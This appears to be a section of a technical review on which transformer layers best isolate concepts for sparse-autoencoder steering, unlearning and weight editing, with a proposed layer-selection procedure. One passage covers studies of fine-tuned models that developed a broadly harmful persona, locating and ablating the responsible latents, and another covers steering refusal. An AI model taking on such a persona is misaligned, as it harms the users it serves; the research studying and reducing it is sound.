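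## Which layers hold the most isolated concepts?

Published layer-by-layer results favor different layers and don't support a general rule such as choosing a middle layer. Most of them also measure something narrower than isolation. Some show whether a latent responds to particular words or changes the output, and others show how much two kinds of input activate the same latents.

### Input latents and output latents

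In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) looked for two kinds of latent at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. An input latent mainly detects particular tokens in the text, and an output latent mainly makes the model produce particular tokens. The scores for both start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to a latent's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between. The 20 tokens with the highest resulting logits form a list $\ell$.

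For the input score, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and find the token in each where it fires most. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear in the logit lens list:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent by a large factor. They then find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest among the possible next tokens. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

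$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is mostly the token's gain in probability.

A latent at layer 8 that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it only made the model repeat the word "school". A latent for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderately amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

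Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents per layer. In the first half of both models, latents typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In the layers between, both scores were low.

These scores concern whether a latent can control a concept at all, and they don't measure how many other concepts it changes.

Removing latents with low output scores did make steering more effective. The first test counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in a short generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score depends on the same list of tokens. The AxBench ratings provide a more independent check. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers:

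| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the figures AxBench reported. Compared with their own rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The better layer also changed, from layer 31 with all latents to layer 20 after the strictest filter. A developer could therefore choose a different layer depending on whether they compare the average latents at each layer or the best ones.

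### Token coherence in the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classified latents using only the weights of the model and the SAE. They multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. A latent passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens were spelled alike, the model represented those tokens similarly, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. The cut-off for each condition was the median at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

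On average, about 24% of latents passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share started near zero and climbed to over 50% at the last layer.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to how the models handle tokens. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end, while Llama uses separate matrices. In Gemma, an early latent that detects "cold" can therefore have a decoder direction that points towards "cold" as an output. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder directions with its input embeddings, many early latents passed, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The left side of Gemma's U-shape therefore probably comes largely from latents that detect tokens, which fits the high input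 scores that Arad and colleagues found there. Arad and colleagues' input score would probably miss many early detectors in Llama, because it relies on the decoder direction.

The tests identify latents that directly affect the model's word predictions. Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 latents that had passed the tests at each of several layers and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents that had failed.

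But token coherence does not measure isolation. A latent for "Hogwarts" in several spellings could pass the spelling test even if suppressing it damaged other fantasy writing. A latent for school stories that promotes "teacher", "dormitory" and "exam" would probably fail, however well isolated it was. The dip in the middle of Gemma is therefore not evidence that concepts are more entangled there.

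Middle-layer latents may instead affect the output largely through attention. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each latent's decoder direction interacts with the next layer's attention, and found the largest interactions in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Changing such a latent can alter which tokens the model draws information from, a side effect that isn't visible in the list of tokens the latent promotes.

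### Latents shared between languages

Comparisons between languages provide some of the most detailed evidence on how overlap varies with depth. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the latents active on different versions of 300 sentences at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. When only the script changed, the Jaccard overlap stayed high until a sharp drop near the output. When the language changed, the overlap was high in the early layers and declined through the second half of the model. Paraphrases within one language had an overlap of about 0.63 at most depths. Even when the script, language and wording all changed, sentences with the same meaning had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with a baseline of 0.13. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

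The best layer depends on what the developer wants to separate. A later layer looks more promising for changing French without changing other languages, because languages share fewer latents there. The lower-middle layers may be better for removing Harry Potter knowledge in every language, because languages share more of the latents that carry a sentence's meaning in those layers.

Counts of specialised latents show a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 language-specific latents among about two million, most of them in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) also found substantial overlap between languages in the middle layers of BLOOM-560M, though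 it studied the model's neurons rather than SAE latents.

These results describe when latents fire, but interventions also provide evidence. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two most specific latents for each language, one layer at a time. This made the models much worse at predicting text in the target language than in other languages, so the ablation was fairly selective. The damage to the target language varied widely between layers, but a layer with more damage is more selective only if the damage to other languages increases by less.

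### Probing, unlearning and refusal

Karvonen and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests on Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Sparse probing scores increased with depth, but scores for unlearning hazardous biology were best at earlier layers. At layers 19 and 31, the unlearning scores were close to zero for every SAE width. A developer who chose the layer with the highest probing score would have picked the worst of the three for unlearning.

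A score near zero is evidence of entanglement only if every setting that affected the biology answers also damaged performance on other subjects too much to pass the 99% limit. The score could also be near zero because the latents had little effect on the biology answers.

The first explanation is plausible if the model has already retrieved the biological facts by then, because suppressing latents that recognise the topic would come too late. Promoting a word doesn't have this problem, so removing knowledge and introducing words may require different layers. This may be why layer 31 could be poor for unlearning but better than layer 20 in the unfiltered steering test by Arad and colleagues.

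Not all steering gets easier towards the output, however. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to push along a latent's decoder direction to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They tried strengths up to 20 on latents that they had chosen for their relevance to harmful requests and their effect on the output:

| Model | Layer | Depth | Latents that never reached the target | Average strength for the rest |
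|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0% | 6.71 |

Steering needed more force at the deeper layer in all three models. Khan and colleagues could not use the results from layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B because the text became too incoherent. SAE width made little difference at layer 20 of that model, where 11% of latents missed the target in the 65,000-latent SAE and 12% in the 16,000-latent SAE.

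In the same experiment, latents whose decoder directions were close to many others could generally be steered with less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was as strong as $-0.546$. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also moves the activation along its neighbours, which helps if they promote refusal too. A layer could therefore be easy to steer because its latents are poorly isolated. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but Duan found that latents with more crowded directions affected a larger number of later latents in GPT-2-small.

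### Misaligned personas

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) searches for latents that control a harmful persona and compares layers by the strength of those latents' effects. It studies models that developed broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, then selected the 200 latents whose decoder directions were most similar to the difference. They steered with each latent and measured how much it changed the probability of harmful answers to 32 multiple-choice questions.

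The latents with the largest effects were concentrated around layers 7 to 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 11 to 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers chose layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen for closer study. At Llama's layer 11, they found latents for evil personas, psychological manipulation and deliberate nonsense. Ablating ten selected latents at the chosen layer of each model substantially reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them, and the text remained coherent.

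This is good evidence that latents at those layers influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is better isolated there. The comparison between layers measured only how much steering changed the harmful answers, and the ablation test checked coherence but not effects on other concepts. One of the ten Llama latents responds to opposites in general, including antonyms, so ablating it might impair harmless tasks about word meanings, which the test would not detect.

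### The case of 9.8 and 9.11

The layer with the least overlap is not always where an intervention works. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied an error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but it answered correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval compared 20 active latents from each format at several layers. Dividing the number of shared latents by 20 gives his overlap percentage, and dividing it by the number of distinct latents gives the Jaccard overlap:

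| Layer | Latents shared by both formats | Overlap | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 16 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 13 | 8 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 14 | 12 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 25 | 12 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 31 | 16 | 80% | 0.67 |

In layers 0 to 6 the overlap was about 60%. It fell to 10% in layers 7 and 8 and rose to 80% at layer 10. Sandoval describes the two formats as separating and then becoming entangled again. At the later layers, many of the same latents were active in both formats, but at different strengths. One latent had an activation of 15.1 in the failing format and 9.8 in the working one.

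With the logit lens, Sandoval found that the predictions for the two formats clearly diverged at layer 25. He tried to repair the error there by copying the whole activation from the working format into the failing one, but this produced gibberish, as it did at the surrounding layers. He then copied only the attention output and let the rest of the model run normally. At layer 10, this corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. At layers 6 to 9, the error remained or the output was ambiguous, and at layers 11 to 28, the answer was wrong again. Copying in the opposite direction at layer 10 caused the error in the format that normally worked.

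Each layer has 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Sandoval reports that copying any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 was enough, while 7 were too few and odd-numbered heads never worked.

If the results are right, the repair failed where the two formats shared the fewest latents and succeeded where they shared the most. One counterexample is enough to show that low overlap doesn't guarantee a successful intervention. It can't establish that high overlap helps, and layer 31, which had the same overlap as layer 10, was outside the range Sandoval tested.

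Sandoval also used a different kind of intervention, replacing attention outputs rather than changing latents. Copying a component between two runs may work better when their representations are similar, because the later parts of the model can then use it. Ablating a shared latent affects both runs. High overlap could therefore help when copying components but be harmful when ablating latents. The two sets of latents also came from different formats of the same question, so the percentages don't show how far numerical comparison overlaps with other concepts.

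The 1,000 successful trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating the same prompt adds little information. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, but the error appeared in only two of them, and the repair failed in one of those. The paper also lists the same two latent numbers for layers 10 and 13, with almost identical changes in strength. Since SAEs at different layers have unrelated latents, one of the layer labels may be wrong.

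### Why layers are hard to compare

A difference between two layers can come from their SAEs, for example from their widths, rather than from the model. Fereidouni and colleagues found higher separability in wider SAEs, whereas the TPP, SCR and absorption results for Gemma Scope got worse as width increased. A comparison between a narrow SAE at layer 12 and a wide one at layer 20 could therefore favour either layer, depending on the measure. Using the same width at both layers helps, but a layer that represents more distinct concepts may still need a wider SAE to separate them equally well.

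Sparsity causes a similar problem, since separability scores tend to be higher for sparser SAEs, while TPP and RAVEL scores tend to be higher for denser ones. Two SAEs of the same width and sparsity can also differ in reconstruction error. If one fails to capture much of the Harry Potter concept, its latents for that concept may overlap little with its latents for other fiction because both sets lack the relevant information.

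Adding a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a larger activation less. A vector of length 10, added at a right angle, rotates an activation of length 50 by about 11 degrees but an activation of length 200 by only about 3. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, steering seemed harder at deeper layers, but this could partly reflect larger activations there, because they tested the same strengths at every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusts for the scale of the residual stream when it compares steering at different layers.

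The size of the activations can also affect tests that use probes. Chanin notes that SCR and TPP scores depend on the probes' training settings, including a penalty on large weights. At a layer with larger activations, a probe can produce the same output with smaller weights, so the same penalty has less effect. Using identical settings at every layer therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between layers.

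An intervention at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can amplify it or spread it to other concepts. Fewer layers remain after an intervention near the output, so it will tend to disturb fewer later latents even if it changes the text just as broadly. The original absorption measure depended on ablation effects, which fade once attention has moved the information to another token, so it worked only at early and middle layers. Karvonen and colleagues replaced it with the share of a first-letter direction that comes from absorbing latents instead of the main latents for that letter. This measure works at every layer but, unlike the original, doesn't test whether the absorbing latents affect the model's answer.

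How carefully latents are described can also change the comparison between layers. In *From Input to Output* (2026), initial explanations predicted the effects of latents much better at layer 24 than at layer 0, with scores of 0.468 and 0.230. After an automated agent refined the explanations, both scores were about 0.7. The layer 0 latents had seemed harder to understand partly because their initial explanations were poor.

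### Are middle layers best?

For some abstract behaviours, middle layers appear to work better than very early ones. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) reports a safety score of 83% when steering several middle layers, 71% when steering one middle layer and 38% when steering early layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* adds directions computed from contrasting examples instead of SAE latents, and reports that the best layers for several behaviours were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

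However, the best layers in Qwen2.5 were 63% to 70% of the way through. Differences between concepts are just as large. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which used a different method without SAEs, found that the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in the Qwen model, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. For sentiment, the best layers in the same models were 21, 16 and 15. The best layer for refusal in Mistral would therefore have been a poor guide to the best layer for sentiment in Mistral or for refusal in Qwen.

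Models with the same architecture can have different best layers for steering if they were trained differently. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining many tokens at once. Two of them, MDLM and SEDD, have the same architecture but different training losses. Steering in MDLM was strongest at layers 5 to 7, although a probe detected the concept best at layer 8. In SEDD, steering at layers 8 to 10 changed the output by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7.

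There may be no single best layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering was spread across neighbouring layers, so it intervened on five consecutive layers at once.

Middle layers aren't always best for steering or for isolating concepts. The results that favour them come mostly from tests of how strongly an intervention changes its target, and these results don't compare its effects on a broad range of other concepts. A middle layer is a reasonable place to start testing interventions on a behaviour such as refusal, but there is little reason to assume that concepts are less entangled there.

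## How can these measures be used to choose a layer?

Since no layer is best for every concept, a developer has to compare layers for each model and concept. Some published methods do this with a score, and others avoid the choice by intervening on several layers. The scores help find candidate layers but don't rank them reliably. Most of the comparisons measure how well an intervention works, but not what else it changes.

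### Scoring a layer by its most specific latent

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, used SAEs to decide which layers to edit in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model with 34 layers. They wanted to make the model better at number theory, and they changed its weights instead of its activations.

They first fine-tuned the model on 3,865 number theory problems. The task vector is the change in the weights, $\Delta W = W_{ft} - W_{base}$. Adding all of it to the base weights gives the fine-tuned model, but one can also add only the parts for certain layers.

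To choose the layers, they compared each latent's mean activation on number theory, $\bar{a}^{target}$, with its mean on all other domains, $\bar{a}^{other}$. The score of layer $l$ is the highest ratio among its latents:

$$SP(l) = \max_j \frac{\bar{a}^{target}_{l,j}}{\bar{a}^{other}_{l,j} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. A score of 4 means that the most specific latent is four times as active on number theory as elsewhere. Fourteen layers scored at least 4. Lei and colleagues edited each of them by

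$$W^{(l)}_{new} = W^{(l)}_{base} + \alpha\, \Delta W^{(l)}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$, and left the other 20 layers alone.

The score takes little computation, but it depends on a single latent. In the earlier example with layers P and Q, Q would score 8 and P would score 4 million, because one latent at P never fires on the retain set. A latent that fires on only one passage could inflate the score in the same way. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of latents, so a threshold of 4 may not suit SAEs of a different width.

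Lei and colleagues tested the edit on seven subjects from a mathematics benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Subject | Unedited | All 34 layers edited | 14 layers edited | z-score for 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 29.6 | 30.0 | 39.4 | +3.41 |
| Counting and probability | 33.3 | 33.8 | 41.4 | +2.56 |
| Algebra | 61.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 | +2.87 |
| Geometry | 30.5 | 29.2 | 37.2 | +2.19 |
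| Intermediate algebra | 16.6 | 16.3 | 19.6 | +1.65 |
| Prealgebra | 62.9 | 61.4 | 69.6 | +2.94 |
| Precalculus | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 0.00 |

The z-score is the change in accuracy from the unedited model, divided by its standard error. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so the edit significantly improved accuracy in five of the seven subjects. For number theory, the z-score was +0.13 for editing all the layers and +3.41 for editing the 14. Both z-scores compare an edited model with the original, so their ratio doesn't measure how much better the second edit is. Accuracy was 30.0% with all the layers edited and 39.4% with the 14 edited. That difference has a z-score of about 3.3, so editing the 14 was significantly better than editing every layer.

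The improvement in five subjects is useful if the goal is a model that is better at mathematics, but it isn't evidence that the intervention isolated number theory. The training data and the layer score both targeted number theory, which improved by 9.8 points, but counting and probability also improved by 8.1 points. All seven subjects are mathematical, so the results don't show whether other abilities changed.

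### How well the scores rank layers

Lei and colleagues also compared different sets of layers, using the best strength $\alpha$ for each:

| Layers edited | Number of layers | Number theory z-score | Subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 4.0 | 14 | +3.41 | 5 |
| The same without layers 30 to 32 | 11 | +3.22 | 6 |
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | +2.33 | 6 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | +0.73 | 0 |
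| Layers 17 to 27 | 11 | +2.59 | 3 |

The 11 highest-scoring layers produced no significant gain, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better layer. Raising the threshold to 4.5 had excluded layers 14, 15 and 24, which were apparently essential despite their lower scores. Leaving out layers 30 to 32 hardly mattered, although Lei and colleagues list them among the most specialised. They interpret 4.0 as a boundary between specialised layers and the rest, but the score may be only a rough guide, and this threshold may have happened to include the right layers. They chose the threshold on separate validation data, which makes a lucky choice less likely.

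It is uncertain whether the 14 selected layers work better than a simple block of middle layers. The middle block's z-score of 2.59 corresponds to an accuracy of about 37.0%, or 13 fewer correct answers out of 540, which isn't a significant difference by the same test. The comparison also doesn't include a random set of 14 layers, which would show how much of the gain comes from editing fewer layers. The study is therefore good evidence for editing some layers instead of all, but weaker evidence for choosing them with an SAE score.

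The result doesn't depend much on the strength of the edit. The z-score was at least 2.84 for every strength tested from 0.70 to 1.10. The reported accuracies for different strengths come from the same 540 problems, so the highest may be a slight overestimate.

Two layers with nearly equal scores can also give clearly different results. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, removed nudity from the images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose a layer by its attention weights and only then used an SAE to find latents there. Their sensitivity score for layer $l$ averages over $N$ pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive and a harmless version:

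$$SS(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[SA_k(l) - CD_k(l)\right]$$

$SA_k$ is the average attention weight between the sensitive words and the noun they describe. $CD_k$ measures how much the attention of the remaining words differs between the two versions. A layer scores highly if its $SA_k$ is high and its $CD_k$ is low.

The score was highest at layer 10. An image classifier found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images and 5 after an intervention at layer 10. It found 17 after an intervention at layer 9, which had a similar score, and 24 at layer 3, where the score had its first peak. Intervening at any of the three layers removed more than 96% of the detections, so the score was useful for finding workable layers. But choosing layer 9 over layer 10 because their scores were similar would have left more than three times as many detections. The comparison counted only unwanted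 content, so layer 10 might not be the layer where intervening did the least damage to other content.

### Restricting an edit with SAE directions

A developer can also use an SAE to narrow the edit itself. Lei and colleagues tried projecting the task vector onto the decoder directions of latents specific to number theory. The projection kept only about 2.1% of the edit's size with SAEs of 16,384 latents and about 3.5% with SAEs of 262,144. Neither version gave a significant gain in any subject.

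Their explanation is that decoder directions describe activations, while a task vector describes changes to the weights that compute them, so the two have little in common. This may be right, but the filtered edit was also nearly 50 times smaller, and its best version used a multiplier of only 0.70. The test therefore can't show whether the edit was in the wrong directions or too weak. Scaling the filtered edit up to the original size would help separate these explanations. Accuracy in number theory did rise by 4.3 points, to 33.9%. Lei and colleagues consider their samples large enough to detect changes of about 4 points, but this rise had a z-score of only 1.50.

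Shi and colleagues used SAE directions to protect other concepts. They subtract the contribution of the sensitive latents from an activation, run the encoder again, and record how much every other latent changes. If $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ before the subtraction and $z'_j$ its activation afterwards, the coupling is

$$\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[|z_j - z'_j|\right]$$

They treat the harmless latents with the highest coupling as the ones to protect. If $d$ is the combined direction of the sensitive latents, and $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the protected decoder directions, they subtract a multiple of

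$$d^* = (I - P)\,d$$

This removes the part of the push that lies in the protected space. At layer 10, the images matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's did, with a CLIP score of 31.33 against 31.34. Their FID, a measure of statistical distance from the original model's images, was 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the next best method.

The protection isn't complete, because a push at right angles to a latent's decoder direction can still change its activation, which depends on the encoder direction. The coupling is still an attractive measure for comparing layers, because it takes both directions into account and a developer could compute it at every layer from stored activations. Like the other measures that take little compute, it doesn't account for the layers after the one being measured.

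### Working on more than one layer

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a layer separately for each token. Let $J$ be the log-probability of the next token, and $h_l$ the activation vector at layer $l$. The attribution score is

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} J \cdot h_l$$

which estimates how much the log-probability would fall if $h_l$ were set to zero. For each token, they take the layer with the highest score. They standardise the scores across layers first, but this can't affect the choice, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. They then train one SAE on the chosen activations from all the layers.

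The attribution score measures how much a layer matters for predicting the next word, not how well it isolates a concept. If a passage about Hogwarts continues with "the", the chosen layer is the one most important for predicting "the".

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by steering latents associated with helpful or harmful answers. A language model judged whether steering improved each answer. Amplifying helpful latents improved 62.5% of answers, and suppressing them improved 35.0%. Amplifying harmful latents improved 35.7%, and suppressing them improved 62.9%. As expected, amplification worked better for helpful latents and suppression worked better for harmful ones. With an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11, amplifying helpful latents improved only 26.0% of answers. This comparison used only one fixed layer, and another might have done better.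 The SAEs were also trained on different activations, which may explain part of the gap.

Of 100 latents that Zeng and colleagues examined, 87 activated at only one layer, so their method may be closer to choosing a layer for each latent than for each token. The method also complicates interventions. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction moved its predictions about 4.5 times as far from the original as a TopK SAE's reconstruction did. A developer would have to separate that change from the effect of steering.

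Intervening on several layers at once makes it harder for later layers to restore a concept. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, fine-tune a model to suppress chosen latents at several layers. The developer picks the layers beforehand. At each one, the method finds the latents that fire on many more tokens of the target set than of the retain set, then keeps those whose total activation on the target set is also high relative to the retain set. Training minimises

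$$L = \alpha L_{unlearn} + \beta L_{retain} + \gamma L_{coherence}$$

The first term penalises activity in the selected latents on the target set. The second penalises any change in the activations on the retain set, and the third penalises any change in the final layer's activations on 20 harmless sentences about the target domain. The first two terms are averaged over the chosen layers, so the loss would rise if the model rebuilt the concept at a later chosen layer and activated the selected latents there.

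In Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.29% to 30.93%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.81% to 74.13%. With RMU, the earlier method that changes weights, accuracy was 34.54% on hazardous biology and 67.75% on ordinary biology. Ordinary biology is a stronger test of selectivity than the unrelated exam subjects that Farrell and colleagues used.

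Ashuach and colleagues also removed knowledge of Harry Potter. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 74.19% to 29.52% in Llama and from 63.06% to 25.65% in Gemma-2-2B. General MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points in Llama and 4 in Gemma. RMU scored higher overall in Llama, where its text was more fluent, and CRISP scored higher overall in Gemma. The reported results don't cover knowledge of other fiction, so it is unclear how well CRISP would preserve knowledge of Narnia or Tolkien's books.

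### Isolation and causal effect

The layer where a concept is most isolated may not be the layer where changing it has the most effect. The reason follows from the structure of the residual stream. If $F_m$ is what layer $m$ adds to the stream, then a push $\Delta$ at layer $l$ changes the final vector $h_L$ by

$$h'_L - h_L = \Delta + \sum_{m>l}\left[F_m(h'_{m-1}) - F_m(h_{m-1})\right]$$

The first term is the push, which stays in the residual stream. The sum is the response of the later layers, which can strengthen or cancel the push.

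Later layers can undo an early intervention. Suppose a developer removes the Hogwarts concept cleanly from one token at layer 5. If the passage also mentions Dumbledore and quidditch, later attention layers can bring information from those words to the edited token, and later MLPs can retrieve what the model knows about the school. Their outputs then counteract the intervention, and the concept returns.

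After a late intervention, few terms remain in the sum. The intervention can still make particular words more or less likely, but the model has already done most of its computation. Ablating a Hogwarts latent near the output might suppress the word "Hogwarts" without changing an answer that earlier layers had derived from the concept, such as the headmaster's name.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments of Templeton and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs available for all 32 layers. Consistent with this account, steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and had little influence in late ones. They call this a qualitative impression because they lacked the resources for a thorough comparison.

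An example from Ronge and colleagues shows that a late latent can be both weaker and less isolated. A coffee latent at layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A latent at layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it also fired on the "coff" in "coffin". When they suppressed it with a coefficient of $-20$, the model used related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral.

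Evidence from image generation also suggests that removing a concept at one layer may not remove it from the output. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes a fast search for the latents of 20 objects, including cats, towers and the sea, in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The search runs separately at each candidate layer, and Baker leaves a rule for choosing between layers to future work.

At each layer, the search ranks latents with the same kind of contrast score as SAUCE, but computes it only over the part of the image that shows the object. It then finds the smallest number of latents with which a probe reaches 95% of its accuracy with all of them. The search sets the suppression strength using a second probe, which takes the activations directly as input. It chooses the weakest suppression at which this probe detects the object in at most 5% of the image patches where it detected the object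 before suppression.

Baker compared four blocks of the model. The removal score is the average of two rates: how often the target object disappears, and how often other objects remain recognisable. A model that recognised every object and removed none would score 0.5. A higher FID means that the images changed more overall. The last two columns use a strength chosen by generating images and checking the results:

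| Block | Removal, strength set by probe | FID | Removal, strength set by images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last downsampling block | 0.833 | 9.9 | 0.911 | 10.4 |
| Middle block | 0.694 | 27.2 | 0.714 | 13.6 |
| First upsampling block | 0.800 | 17.7 | 0.846 | 13.0 |
| Second upsampling block | 0.706 | 55.9 | 0.756 | 31.5 |

Having the same effect on a probe at different blocks doesn't guarantee that the outputs will change equally. Every block had the same probe target, but the results differed widely, and even at the best block the target object disappeared from only 67.6% of the images. Baker notes that later blocks and the text prompt can restore the concept. For some objects, the search may also have reached its maximum strength before it met the 5% target.

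Results differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. When the probe set the strength at the best block, the intervention removed bears almost perfectly, with a score of 0.990, but left the sea untouched at 0.500. Choosing the strength by looking at images raised the score for the sea to 0.880, but the score for humans stayed at 0.510. The block that is best on average might therefore be a poor choice for a particular object.

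### A procedure for choosing a layer

The following steps combine parts of these methods with the tests described earlier. None of the studies above tests the whole sequence.

1. Define the target and retain sets. For Harry Potter, the retain set should contain separate groups for Narnia, Tolkien, school stories and general text, so that a serious overlap with one of them can't disappear in an average. The developer should divide each group into three parts: one for choosing latents and layers, one for setting the strength, and one for the final comparison. It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect on the target is necessary.

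2. Match the SAEs. They should have the same width, a similar number of active latents and the same training data at every layer. The developer should also train a probe on the reconstruction error, to check that the SAE hasn't missed part of the Harry Potter concept.

3. Compute an inexpensive score at every layer. One option is the shared activation mass with each retained concept, keeping the highest value. The number of latents that a probe needs, as in Baker's search, shows how widely the concept is spread. Neither measure reveals whether the latents affect the output, so the developer should add a small intervention, such as ablating the best few latents and checking a handful of answers.

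4. Shortlist about five layers at different depths. The list should include layers whose scores are nearly tied, given the difference between layers 9 and 10 in the work of Shi and colleagues. It should also include a middle layer and a randomly chosen one, to test whether the score is any better than a simple guess. Low overlap alone isn't a sufficient reason to include a layer, since Sandoval's repair of the number-comparison error failed where the overlap was lowest.

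5. Intervene at each layer with enough strength to produce the same effect on the target. If $T_l(\alpha)$ is the fall in accuracy on Harry Potter questions at layer $l$ and strength $\alpha$, and $\tau$ is the required fall, the strength to use is

$$\alpha_l = \min\{\alpha : T_l(\alpha) \geq \tau\}$$

The developer should measure $T_l$ on the model's answers and not with a probe at the edited layer. Invented figures for three layers show why equal strength would be unfair:

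| | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on Harry Potter at strength 4 | 10 points | 30 points | 5 points |
| Fall on other fiction at strength 4 | 2 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Strength needed for a fall of 30 points | 12 | 4 | Not reached |
| Fall on other fiction at that strength | 6 points | 4 points | – |

At strength 4, layer 12 seems to cause the most collateral change, but it is also the only layer where the intervention removes much of the concept. When the layers are compared at equal effect on the target concept, layer 12 causes less collateral change than layer 6. Layer 20 is excluded because no usable strength achieves that effect.

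6. Choose the layer with the least collateral change on the data set aside in the first step. Fresh data matters because the best of many layers on the earlier data will tend to look better than it is. The developer should check the worst-affected concept as well as the average, and consider the size of the test. With 540 questions per layer and accuracies near 35%, two layers have to differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to be significant. If the best layers are closer than that, more questions would help, or the developer can take the layer that needs the weaker intervention.

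## Can entanglement be optimised directly?

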